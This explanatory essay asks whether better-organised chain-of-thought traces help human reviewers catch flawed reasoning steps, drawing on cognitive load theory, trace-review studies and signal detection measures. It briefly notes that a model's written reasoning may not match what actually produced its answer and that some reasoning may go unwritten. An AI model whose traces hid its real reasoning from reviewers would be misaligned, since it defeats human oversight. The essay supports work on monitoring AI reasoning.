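# Cognitive load and human review of long chain-of-thought reasoning: does structure reduce missed errors?

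## Long reasoning traces and the people who check them

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. Educational psychologists built a theory around it to explain why students learn more from some lessons than from others with the same content. The theory may also apply to people who check AI models' reasoning for mistakes. These models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and much of the text is badly organised. If bad organisation takes up working memory that readers need for checking, better organisation should help them catch more errors. This is plausible but could easily be false, because the theory grew out of research on learning, and finding a mistake in an argument is a different task from learning to construct an argument.

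### What a trace looks like

A *trace*, or chain of thought, is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained traces by asking a model to work step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write them unprompted, mostly by rewarding reasoning that ends in a correct answer. That reward does little to make traces readable. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way, wrote traces that were hard to read and switched between languages, and that the company added further training stages to fix this in its successor, DeepSeek-R1.

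Marjanović and colleagues repeatedly found the same stages in R1's traces. The model restates the problem, then breaks it into parts and reaches an interim answer in one long pass. It then goes through rounds of reconsideration, which tend to begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively", before making a final decision. There can be many rounds even when the problem is trivial. Asked how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 of blue and half that much white, R1 got 3 on the first pass, then reconsidered the meaning of "half that much" three times. On a harder problem, about seating eight people round a table with three of them together, the first pass gave the correct answer, 720, but by the twentieth round the model had also arrived at 240 and 480.

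Other models differ, though it is unclear by how much. Marjanović and colleagues found a similar process in Alibaba's Qwen3 and a very different one in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Yet Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasoningFlow* that gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote traces with much the same structure. That study compared small patterns, such as a calculation followed by a plan to verify it, so the models may use similar patterns but arrange them differently over a whole trace.

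The problem in this short invented excerpt is how many boxes of 12 pens a school must buy if it needs 150 pens and already has 20.

> 1. The school needs 150 pens.
> 2. 150 / 12 = 12.5, so it must buy 13 boxes.
> 3. Wait, it already has 20 pens, so it needs only 130.
> 4. 130 / 12 is about 10.8, so 11 boxes.
> 5. Check: 11 × 12 = 132, which is enough.
> 6. Alternatively, start from the 13 boxes.
> 7. The 20 pens would fill two boxes, so 13 − 2 = 11.
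> 8. Same answer, good.
> 9. Let me check once more: 132 + 20 = 152, and that is more than 150.
> 10. So the answer is 11.

Sentence 2 is a false start that sentence 3 corrects. Sentence 7 is also false, because two boxes hold 24 pens, and no later sentence corrects it. The answer is still right.

Real traces are much longer. Lee and colleagues had a model split 1,260 traces into about 247,700 units, each a sentence or part of one, or nearly 200 per trace. QwQ-32B averaged 455.6 units on problems from a mathematics competition, while an ordinary chat model averaged 29.2 on debating questions. The reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and went back over a finished answer about 6 times. However, each unit connected on average to only one or two earlier ones. A reader of a long trace may easily follow any single step but struggle to find the earlier steps it depends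 on.

For *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues designed a tool for inspecting reasoning traces of dozens to over a hundred steps, where each step is a sentence. Before building it, they gave nine experienced users a trace containing errors and asked them to understand it, find the flawed steps and explain the causes. Several complained that the text was too long and had no summary. Four said they could not trace premises to conclusions once the model had branched off or corrected itself. Eight of the nine sometimes or often read traces in their own work, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain these complaints. Their answers show how hard the trace felt to read, but we cannot tell from them how many errors the participants missed.

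### What a reviewer may be asked to find

A *reviewer* is anyone who reads a trace to judge whether it is sound. Reviewers may have to decide whether the answer is right, identify which step is wrong, or decide whether the text shows what actually led the model to its answer. People often call all three tasks "checking", but they differ greatly in difficulty, and a reviewer can succeed at one and fail at another.

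The best evidence on how reviewers' agreement varies with what they are judging comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from three leading models. In a pilot, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if steps one apart counted as agreement. The researchers had asked the models for numbered steps, and agreement on raw traces, which are less tidy, might well be worse.

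Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a *flawed step*, which in general is a step that is false or does not follow from what it rests on. Yeadon and colleagues needed a more precise definition, so they asked for the earliest step where the model commits to a false claim. Under their rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. An annotator following this rule would have to name sentence 2 in the excerpt about pens, even though the model withdrew it one line later. Someone looking for the error that still stands at the end would name sentence 7. Cases like sentence 2 are common. Lee and colleagues found that most of the false steps in reasoning models' traces played no part in deriving the final answer, though a model, not a person, judged which steps were false.

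A right answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Of the 237 physics solutions, 130 were sound throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained an error in the reasoning. A reviewer who checks only final answers would pass all 24. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the correct answer to eight AI models reviewing the solutions, the share of errors the models caught in solutions with wrong answers rose by 30 percentage points. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning.

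It is harder to tell whether a trace shows how the model got its answer, because a written argument can be valid and still have little to do with that process. Lee and colleagues compared the links between steps that a reader would infer from the text with measurements of which steps influenced which others inside the model, and found that the two did not match. A model may also do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and a reviewer cannot recover that reasoning from the trace, however carefully they read it.

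The discussion below focuses on finding the flawed step, because that is the task where the organisation of the text is most likely to matter. Someone with an answer key can mark the answer without reading the trace, and someone who wants to know what led the model to its answer needs evidence from outside the text.

### Why people still read traces

In late 2026 AI models do much of the first reading of other models' reasoning, but a human reviewer's working memory still matters, most simply because the AI readers are not good enough yet. Without the reference answer, the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested averaged 0.637 in balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. Guessing gives 0.5. Scores varied across the eight, which ranged from fairly weak models to Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest available,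 but the average is low for a method that researchers have proposed as one layer in the oversight of AI systems.

Someone also has to decide what the right verdict was. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists annotate 174 of their 237 physics solutions and had two AI models debate all of them. When the physicists and the models both named a flawed step, they named the same one about half the time. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, though he consulted AI models as he did so. He set 42 labels himself, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a right answer but a flawed argument, so the labels depended most on human judgement where flaws were hardest to see.

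Other projects use people in a similar way. For *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), a system that reasons about data recorded over time, two doctoral students each rated the same 1,000 traces, using cards that showed each trace beside statistics recomputed from the raw data. *ReasoningLens* (2026), a tool for displaying and auditing traces, has a test set of 130 examples with planted errors, accepted after people reviewed every candidate by hand.

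Automatic checkers also make work for people. The tool by Chen and colleagues marks steps that look wrong and leaves the user to confirm them. On one trace of 154 statements, it found every real error, but only about 5% of the statements it marked were errors. It had misjudged one early step and so marked many later steps that depended on it, which left a person to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

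### Who gets to see the raw text

How much of a model's reasoning a reviewer can see depends on which company made the model. OpenAI does not release raw reasoning through its API, the interface programmers use to call its models, but it provides a summary on request. It warns that the hidden reasoning may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Google also offers only summaries, according to *Gemini thinking*, its guide to the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an API that returns the chain of thought itself.

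Chen and colleagues surveyed seven developers in March 2026 and listed Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, contradicts this: "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Programmers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models return no reasoning text by default. The table below relies on the March survey for xAI, Qwen and Mistral, and for all the chat products.

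| Developer | Through the API | In the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary on request | Summary |
| Google | Summary on request | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary on request | Summary |
| xAI | Nothing | Summary |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

A summary leaves out the false starts in a reasoning trace, but it may also leave out a flawed step, so a reviewer may find the summary clear and sound and miss the error. Programmers who had used Gemini's raw reasoning to find where the model's logic went wrong noticed the loss when Google stopped showing it. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, one complains of no longer being able to diagnose problems accurately. The software developer Armin Ronacher, writing in August 2026, regretted the secrecy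 but had some sympathy with it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do show their traces, and he found these long and confusing enough to justify keeping them separate from what users normally see.

Most people who review raw traces work with open-weight models or inside the companies that keep their traces private. Reviewers without access to raw traces check a summary, or a solution that the model wrote for review.

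### Working memory and the three kinds of load

Working memory is small. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, give or take two, but what counts as an item depends on what a person already knows. A *schema* is an organised piece of long-term knowledge that lets someone handle many details as one item. A teacher who has set a hundred problems like the one about pens sees "subtract what you have, divide, round up" as a single familiar step. A child has to keep track of each part separately, which leaves less room for noticing that 20 pens do not fill two boxes.

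The educational psychologist John Sweller set out cognitive load theory in 1988, after studying how learners solve problems. He found that they often used means–ends analysis, comparing their current position with the goal and looking for a move that narrows the gap. This method can produce the right answer, but Sweller argued that it uses so much working memory that little is left for building the schema that would make the next problem easier. He therefore advised teachers to spare students that effort, for instance by giving them worked examples.

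The theory came to distinguish three kinds of load. *Intrinsic load* comes from the material itself, given what the reader knows, and grows with the number of pieces the reader must hold together at once. *Extraneous load* comes from the material's presentation. In the excerpt about pens, understanding why 10.8 boxes means 11 is intrinsic. Having to remember at sentence 6 that "the 13 boxes" are the ones the model gave up in sentence 3 is extraneous, because better organisation would make this unnecessary. *Germane load* is the effort of building schemas. Sweller and his colleagues later stopped counting it as a separate load and treated it as the working memory a learner devotes to the intrinsic part of the task. It matters less for a reviewer, who wants to find the error and may not care about learning from it.

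Reorganising a trace for a given reader can reduce only extraneous load, because the subject matter stays as hard as it was. The prediction for reviewers is therefore only that reorganising a trace should free some working memory, and that they should use it for checking. This could fail if disorder takes up less working memory than people think, or if reviewers respond to the lighter load by reading faster and trusting the trace more.

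To test the prediction, researchers would have to show reviewers the same reasoning, flawed steps included, in a disorganised version and an organised one, and measure whether the organised version lowers the *miss rate* without raising the *false-alarm rate*. The miss rate is the share of flawed traces or steps that reviewers pass as sound, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they mark as flawed. A lower miss rate means little if false alarms rise with it, because reviewers who have simply become more suspicious will miss fewer flaws but wrongly flag more sound steps. It is also not enough for reviewers to prefer the organised version.

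## How disorganised text could make a reviewer miss an error

### What it takes to check one step

To check a step in a trace, a reviewer has to find the premises it depends on, remember them, work out what follows from them and compare that with what the model wrote. A reviewer who finds the wrong premise, or forgets the right one while returning to the step, can reason correctly and still pass a flawed step.

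Cognitive load theorists describe how demanding such a task is by its *element interactivity*, the number of pieces of information a person must keep in mind at once to understand or check something. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, define an element as anything a person has to process and learn. Elements interact when nobody can make sense of one without the others. Learning the symbols of the periodic table is hard because there are so many, but element interactivity is low because a student can learn them one at a time. Element interactivity is higher in algebra because changing any part of an expression usually means thinking about the whole of it, as Sweller (2023) notes in *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*.

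The number of elements in a given step also depends on the reader. Someone fluent in algebra takes in (a + b)/c = d, and how to solve it for a, as a single element, while a beginner has to hold several in mind at once. Sweller accepts that researchers can only estimate element interactivity, because an exact figure would require knowing what is in a person's long-term memory.

The inference itself brings intrinsic load. If a conclusion rests on three premises, the reviewer must relate it to all three, however tidy the trace is. Searching for those premises adds extraneous load, because the reviewer has to remember what to look for while reading other text, some of it full of similar numbers. A longer search also makes the premises harder to hold in mind, since working memory keeps new information only briefly. Comparing the premises with the step is easy if the step is still in view and harder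 if the reviewer has scrolled away from it.

At first, theorists used element interactivity only for intrinsic load. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) also applies it to extraneous load, so both can be counted in the same units.

### A stale number in an eight-step calculation

Here is an invented problem. A school puts on a play in a hall with 20 rows of 15 seats, but the front two rows are out of use. It sells all the other seats at £4 each, and pays £250 to hire the hall and 50p to print a programme for each ticket sold. How much profit does it make? A model might write the solution below, with one sentence for each step.

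> 1. The hall has 20 rows of 15 seats.
> 2. So the school sells 20 × 15 = 300 tickets.
> 3. Each ticket costs £4.
> 4. The hall costs £250 to hire.
> 5. Wait, the front two rows are out of use, so it sells 18 × 15 = 270 tickets.
> 6. Ticket income is 270 × £4 = £1,080.
> 7. Programmes cost 300 × £0.50 = £150.
> 8. The school makes £1,080 − £250 − £150 = £680.

The multiplication in step 7 is right, but the model used 300, the figure from step 2, which it had corrected to 270 in step 5. The programmes should cost £135 and the school should make £695. The mistake is harder to spot because the model used the corrected figure in step 6, and a reviewer could reasonably assume that it continued to do so.

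Most people would probably catch this error when the reasoning is eight lines long. If fifty other sentences separated each step from the next, the reviewer would have to scroll back to find out where the 300 came from. In a linked version, a note beside step 7 would read "tickets sold: 300 in step 2, changed to 270 in step 5; price: 50p, from the problem". The table shows how many things the reviewer has to keep in mind at once.

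| Item | Raw trace | Linked version |
|---|---|---|
| In step 7 the model multiplies by 300 | Held | Held |
| The 300 is meant to be the number of tickets sold | Held | Held |
| The 300 comes from step 2 | Held | In the note |
| Step 5 changed it to 270 | Held | Held |
| A programme costs 50p | Held | In the note |
| The model's result was £150 | Held | Still in view |
| Total held | 6 | 3 |

The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that working memory holds about four items, fewer than the seven Miller had proposed. By Cowan's estimate, the raw trace, unlike the linked version, overloads the reviewer.

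This count is only illustrative. Someone else could divide the items differently, and an experienced reviewer might see "old figure used after a correction" as one familiar pattern. A reviewer can also hold fewer items in mind by working in order. If they check that 300 × 50p is £150 and then forget the price and the result, four items remain, which is right at the limit.

The comparison is also biased towards the linked version, because the note about 270 nearly gives the error away. For a fair test, the notes would have to mark every changed value, whether or not the model misused it later. The links must also keep track of corrections, or they could raise the miss rate. If the note read only "300, from step 2", a reviewer could follow it, find 300 there and pass the step with more confidence than someone who had read the whole trace and half remembered the correction.

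### Four effects of presentation

The theory's advice about presentation comes from experiments with students, and researchers developed several parts of it because earlier advice had failed. Sweller recounts that in the 1980s he and his colleague Graham Cooper repeatedly found that beginners learned more algebra by studying worked examples (problems with full solutions) than by solving the same problems themselves. Sweller's group then tested worked examples in geometry and physics and for several years found no such advantage.

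The researchers eventually attributed the difference between algebra and geometry to layout. In an algebra solution, each line follows from the one above it, so a learner needs only those two lines to understand the move from a + b = c to a + b − b = c − b. In geometry, a statement that angle ABC equals angle XYZ is meaningless until the learner has found both angles in a diagram, and every statement requires the same back and forth. When the researchers wrote the statements into the diagram, worked examples beat problem solving again. The *split-attention effect* is theorists' name for the harm done by separating things that make sense only together.

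*Cognitive load as a factor in the structuring of technical material* (Chandler, Sweller and colleagues, 1990) applied the idea to technical training. Cooper gives the example of instructions for testing the insulation of electrical wiring. A trainee reads which lead to connect to the earth wire and which to the active wire, then has to relate the words to a diagram. If the instructions are placed on the diagram, the trainee doesn't have to match the two and can concentrate on the test.

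A reviewer needs no help with a step that follows from the sentence before it. But a step that begins "using the earlier value" cannot be understood alone, so putting that value beside it should help. Lee and colleagues found that each unit of a trace connected on average to only one or two earlier units, so most inferences in a trace are probably undemanding in themselves. Any benefit from better organisation should therefore come mainly where the premises are far away or have changed.

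Deleting text that repeats a diagram can help students learn, which Sweller's group discovered after another wrong assumption, that all text belonged inside its diagram. In one of the diagrams Chandler and Sweller used in 1991, arrows showed how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body, and accompanying sentences described the same flow, for instance from the right ventricle to the pulmonary artery. Moving the sentences into the diagram did not help students learn, but deleting them did. This is the *redundancy effect*. The diagram was enough by itself, so students who also had the sentences spent effort reading text that added nothing.

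Reasoning models repeat themselves a great deal, and a reviewer cannot tell that a second derivation is the same as the first without reading it. Cutting repetition should therefore free some working memory. The blood-flow sentences were correct, and the students lost nothing when they were removed, but a reviewer might lose evidence. In the seating problem, DeepSeek-R1 reached 720 at first and 240 and 480 in later rounds. That disagreement is a good reason to check the reasoning more closely, but someone reading a tidied trace with only the 720 in it would not see it.

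Small amounts of repetition can also help. Ton de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, cites an experiment by Mayer and Johnson in which redundant text helped learners as long as it was short and next to what it described. This suggests that writing "now 270" beside a step is safer than adding a summary paragraph above it.

Students often learn more from a diagram with a spoken explanation than from the same diagram with written text. Theorists attribute this to working memory processing sights and sounds partly separately. Some researchers later found the opposite, and Leahy and Sweller suggested in 2011 that long spoken passages were the cause. Speech disappears, so listeners had to hold each part in memory while the next arrived, a problem known as the *transient-information effect*. In their first experiment written text worked better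 than speech, but speech worked better in the second, which used much shorter passages.

A written trace stays on the page, so this effect should not trouble a reviewer who can scroll back freely. It could matter in an interface that shows one step at a time with no way to return, or in a running summary where each line replaces the last. Scrolling perhaps causes a mild version of the same problem, since text that has left the screen takes time and attention to find again.

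The *signalling effect* is the benefit learners get from cues that show what is important and how the parts fit together. In 2001 Patricia Mautone and Richard Mayer tested it with a lesson on how aeroplanes achieve lift. Students whose version had cues such as headings and connecting phrases were better at applying the explanation to new problems. In a trace, a heading such as "number of tickets" above steps 1, 2 and 5 would help a reviewer find all the sentences relevant to the figure in step 7.

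Deciding what to emphasise is harder in a trace than in a lesson, however. A lesson's writer knows which points are essential, but the essential point for a reviewer is the flawed step, and nobody knows where that is before the review. Headings in the school problem would probably draw attention to ticket income and away from a minor cost like programmes, where the error is. Signals could therefore lower the miss rate for the steps they emphasise and raise it for the rest.

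### When structure should help, and when it should not

These effects do not add up to a general promise that organised text is easier to check. Theorists have traditionally assumed that intrinsic and extraneous load add together. Write I for the intrinsic load of checking a step, E for the extraneous load, and C for the reviewer's capacity, all counted in elements. The reviewer is overloaded when

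I + E > C.

Reorganising the text changes only E, so it should affect misses only if I + E was above C. Suppose C = 4. If I = 2 and E = 1, the total is 3, which the reviewer can already handle, so tidying the text should not affect misses. In the school problem, I and E were each 3, if the three items that the linked version removed count as extraneous. Tidying lowers the total from 6 to 3, so misses should fall. If I = 6 and E = 2, as might be the case for a very hard proof, removing all the extraneous load still leaves 6, and the reviewer remains overloaded. The largest gains should therefore come on steps of moderate difficulty.

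Some experiments support the lower end of this range. Sweller and colleagues describe studies in which students learned to solve mathematical problems, which involved many interacting elements, or to recall definitions, which involved few. Students learned the problems better from worked examples. They learned the definitions better when they produced the answer themselves than when they saw it, so the usual advice was wrong for simple material. Theorists explain expertise reversal in much the same way, because knowing a subject reduces the number of interacting elements.

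Organisation can also add load. If a change removes *r* elements of searching but adds *a* elements of new text to read and relate, the extraneous load becomes E − *r* + *a*, which is lower only if *a* is smaller than *r*. The note beside step 7 has 17 words, so notes of that length beside every unit of a 200-unit trace would give the reviewer 3,400 extra words to read, most of them about steps that follow from the line above. De Jong makes a similar point about diagrams, where putting all the related information in one place can make them unreadable. Adding notes only where a premise is distant or has changed would make more sense, although someone or something would have to identify those places correctly.

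This arithmetic is more useful for deciding what to test than for calculating miss rates. De Jong doubts that the kinds of load simply add up, partly because effort spent understanding the material can make the rest of the work easier. Checking also probably gets worse gradually as people keep more in mind, rather than going from perfect with four things to hopeless with five.

### From learning to checking

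A bigger worry is that almost all of this evidence is about learning. Researchers typically had students study material and tested them afterwards, whereas a reviewer has to find the error while reading and doesn't need to remember the text later.

People can do a task well while learning little from it, as one of the experiments that led to cognitive load theory shows. In 1982 Sweller and his colleagues asked university students to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. The puzzles took between 2 and 10 moves, and all were solved by alternating the two operations, starting with the multiplication. Most students solved them without much difficulty, but very few noticed the rule. Sweller later argued that choosing the next move left them too little capacity to compare the moves they had already made. Similarly, a reviewer might be able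 to check a disorganised trace adequately even if it would be hard to learn from.

A reviewer busy with the arithmetic in each line may miss a stale number because, like the students solving the puzzles, they fail to notice how the lines relate. The comparison is loose, since nobody had asked the students to look for a pattern, while a reviewer knows there may be an error.

Reviewers also have ways of avoiding overload that students in experiments usually lacked. De Jong points out that people without a time limit can do a task one part at a time and write down intermediate results, as almost everyone does with a long calculation. Cognitive load researchers rarely allowed this, and they often gave students very little time, such as about two and a half minutes for one slideshow. De Jong thinks the theory does apply to learning tasks like flying a fighter plane, where there is no chance to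 pause or take notes, but a reviewer reading a trace can do both. De Jong also cites a study by Bodemer and Faust in which students learned better when they could physically move separated pieces of information together than when they had to combine them in their heads. A reviewer who writes "tickets now 270" on a notepad similarly has less to keep in their head.

This is a strong objection, but it changes the prediction more than it refutes it. If reviewers can spend time taking notes instead of relying on memory, a disorganised trace should first slow them down, and they should start to miss errors when they cannot or will not spend the extra time. The two doctoral students who each rated 1,000 traces for TimeOmni-o1 could hardly have taken full notes on every one. Notes also help only if the reviewer writes down the right thing, and at step 5 the reviewer does not yet know that the old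 figure of 300 will reappear.

Long sessions may also make errors easier to miss. Sweller and colleagues report a 2018 experiment in which people who learned mathematics without breaks had less working memory capacity afterwards than people who learned it in spaced sessions. They present this as a new line of research that needs confirming. If the effect holds for reviewers, they would have less capacity for checking near the end of a long trace than at the start.

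Tidier text could also make a reviewer miss errors. Students tend to think they have understood a text well if it was easy to read, but Sweller and colleagues describe ease of reading as a poor guide to what students know. A reviewer could similarly overestimate their understanding of a well-organised trace and check it less carefully.

The experiments closest to reviewing use *erroneous worked examples*, in which students learn by studying solutions that contain mistakes. In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl taught students to solve probability problems, showing some only correct solutions and others a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Students who already knew some probability did better on unfamiliar problems after the mixture, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions only. This is what one would expect if understanding a solution and looking for its mistakes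 compete for the same working memory, and beginners need all of theirs to understand the solution.

Later studies have also found that mistakes can help students learn. In *To err is human, to explain and correct is divine*, which had over 100 students in each condition, those who worked interactively with erroneous examples did better on a delayed test than those who solved problems. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to the reviewer's in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*. They gave 128 students code with or without syntax errors, and with or without logic errors, and hypothesised that students' accuracy in finding and correcting the errors would partly explain how much they learned.

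Even there, finding errors was a way to learn. These researchers varied the errors or the kind of exercise, and did not compare organised and disorganised versions of the same flawed solution. Their results make it plausible that looking for errors is demanding, especially for beginners, but we can't infer from them whether a better layout would lower the miss rate.

### Could any result count against the theory?

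After reviewing the field's 35 most cited articles on education, De Jong made the more basic criticism that cognitive load theory is hard or even impossible to falsify, because "every outcome fits within the theory post-hoc". His argument depends on the old division of load into intrinsic, extraneous and germane. Researchers can call extra load germane if students learn more under it, and extraneous if they learn less.

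He gives an example from 1998, when Sweller and his colleagues described students who practised on varied problems, reported a higher load, and then did better on new problems. They concluded that the extra load must have been germane. In another study published that year, varied practice also helped students learn to find faults in a distillery system, but they did not report a higher load. Both results were compatible with the theory.

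Cognitive load theory could explain any result of a study comparing organised and raw traces. If reviewers missed fewer errors in the organised trace, researchers could say that extraneous load had fallen. If they missed more, researchers could say that the headings and links were redundant, and if there was no difference, that the raw trace was within the reviewers' capacity. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know when a reviewer is overloaded, and de Jong argues that the usual measures of load cannot show this.

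In a published commentary, *Seeking a science of instruction*, Mayer (2009) called the critique thought-provoking and set out to discuss its strengths and limitations. Sweller and others gave a more substantial answer by changing the theory. Sweller and colleagues explain that the 1998 version implied that germane load replaced any extraneous load a teacher removed, so the total load should have stayed the same. Many studies found that the total fell, so the theorists stopped counting germane load as part of it. This removed the category that de Jong's argument relied on most. The data could not have contradicted the theory if it really fitted every outcome.

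Sweller goes further and argues that failed replications have been good for the theory, because each one revealed a condition that researchers had overlooked. The argument is most convincing when researchers then tested the new condition, as Leahy and Sweller did when they shortened the spoken passages and the advantage of speech came back. It is less convincing when researchers explain a failure by saying that the material had too few interacting elements, because nobody can measure element interactivity exactly. A researcher who finds no effect can always say that the task was too simple or the participants knew too much.

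Researchers can close this loophole by recording, before anyone reads the traces, how many premises each flawed step has, how far back these lie, and whether the model changed any of them along the way. The theory implies that better organisation should reduce misses most for steps like step 7 in the school problem, and hardly at all for steps that follow from the line above. If misses fell equally for both, the cause would probably be something other than working memory, such as reviewers taking more time or more interest. And if reviewers often missed stale numbers in the raw traces, and missed them just as often with accurate links beside the steps, it would be hard to blame the search for premises.

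## Measuring missed errors and measuring load

Accuracy gives equal weight to passing a flawed step and flagging a sound one, so reviewers can be more accurate with one layout than with another and still miss more errors. For example, they might judge 90% of the steps in a trace correctly in the first layout and 80% in the second, yet miss twice as many errors in the first.

Signal detection theory measures misses and false alarms separately. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed steps that the reviewer marks as flawed, so the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound steps that the reviewer marks as flawed.

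Suppose reviewers have H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 with layout A, and H = 0.90 and F = 0.20 with layout B. Each group checks 1,000 steps, 10 of which are flawed.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps caught | 8 | 9 |
| Flawed steps missed | 2 | 1 |
| Sound steps wrongly marked | 99 | 198 |
| Share of marked steps that really are flawed | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 80.1% |

Layout B halves the misses but produces 99 more false alarms. It is better only if missing one error does more harm than 99 false alarms, which might be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a homework answer.

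### Sensitivity and suspicion

Even where the trade is worth making, layout B may not have helped anyone to see errors. Imagine that every step gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Flawed steps arouse more of it on average than sound ones, but the two overlap, and the reviewer marks any step that arouses more than a certain amount. Reviewers can then catch more errors in two ways. They can get better at telling flawed steps from sound ones, or they can simply lower the amount of suspicion they require. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well they tell the steps apart, and the *criterion*, c, measures how much suspicion they require:

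d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The inverse normal function, z, turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 0.50 gives 0, 0.80 gives about 0.84, and 0.90 gives about 1.28. Rates below 0.50 give negative values, and because the curve is symmetric, 0.10 gives about −1.28.

For layout A, d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = 0.22. For layout B, d′ = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and c = −0.22. The layouts have the same sensitivity and differ only in criterion. Researchers could have got B's results by keeping layout A and telling reviewers to be more suspicious. A layout that made errors easier to see might raise H to 0.90 and leave F at 0.10, which would give a d′ of 2.56.

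These formulas assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for flawed and sound steps, which may not be true. They also break down at perfect scores, because z(1) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe, replaced a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. Under that rule, a reviewer who catches all of 5 flawed traces gets a hit rate of 0.90, and one who catches all of 50 gets 0.99. If both have a false-alarm rate of 0.10, their d′ values are 2.56 and 3.61, though neither missed a flawed trace. A d′ based on a handful of traces per person is therefore very rough.

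An experiment with AI reviewers shows how accuracy can hide a change of criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models always saw the customer reviews that exposed the problem. The researchers varied the account of the reasoning that came with each recommendation, from none to a long walkthrough that claimed to have checked every requirement. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the detailed walkthrough raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. Yet sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.59. The researchers concluded that the walkthrough had made the models more suspicious but no worse at finding errors.

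The second half of that conclusion depends on only a few recommendations. Without any account of the reasoning, the models missed about 4 of 285 flawed recommendations, and with the detailed account they missed none. If they had still missed those four, d′ would have dropped to about 1.9. When reviewers catch nearly every error, a few items determine whether sensitivity appears to rise or fall, so a study of layouts needs errors that people miss fairly often.

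The same problem arises when people make decisions with help from AI. Researchers usually measure how accurate these people are and how often they agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that neither measure shows whether the way the AI's help is designed has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

### How common the errors are

The share of flawed items in a study can reverse its result. If p is the share of steps that are flawed, then

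accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

The next table applies this to layouts A and B, and to a lazy reviewer who marks every step as flawed without reading it.

| Share of steps that are flawed | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | Accuracy of the lazy reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 89% | 90% |

Three teams could test these layouts on equally skilled reviewers, and one could report that A is better, another that there is no difference, and the third that B is better. In the study where 90% of the steps are flawed, a reviewer who flags every step without checking it scores highest.

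Using more errors than reviewers would normally meet lets researchers run smaller studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%, a study needs roughly 200 judgments of flawed steps in each layout, and more if the same people or traces supply many of them. If only 1% of steps were flawed, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 steps in each layout.

Reporting H and F separately removes p from the calculation, but p may still affect how reviewers behave. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for people working with automatic warning systems. Reviewers who notice that most traces in a study are flawed are right to become more suspicious, and they may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary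 work, where errors are rarer.

Balanced accuracy, the measure that Yeadon and colleagues used for AI reviewers, gives flawed and sound items equal weight however many there are of each. But it still depends on reviewers' suspicion as well as their sensitivity. Reviewers with the same d′ of 2.12 who are suspicious enough to mark 40% of sound steps would catch 97% of the flawed ones, but their balanced accuracy would be 0.78, against 0.85 for both A and B.

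It also matters whether a rate refers to steps or to whole traces. A reviewer who has a 10% chance of wrongly marking each sound step, independent of the other steps, will find fault with about 88% of sound 20-step traces. A 10% false-alarm rate is therefore poor for single steps but might be quite good for whole traces.

### Asking where the error is

A reviewer who says only that a trace contains an error may be guessing. Naming the step where the error lies, called *localisation*, is much harder to get right by luck. In a trace of 20 steps, picking a step at random is correct 5% of the time.

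Suppose a reviewer finds the error in 60 of 100 flawed traces. The reviewer guesses that 20 of the other 40 are also flawed and picks a step at random in each. The hit rate is 80%, but the reviewer names the right step in only about 61 traces, because just one of the 20 random picks is likely to be correct. The localisation score is therefore close to the number of errors the reviewer actually found.

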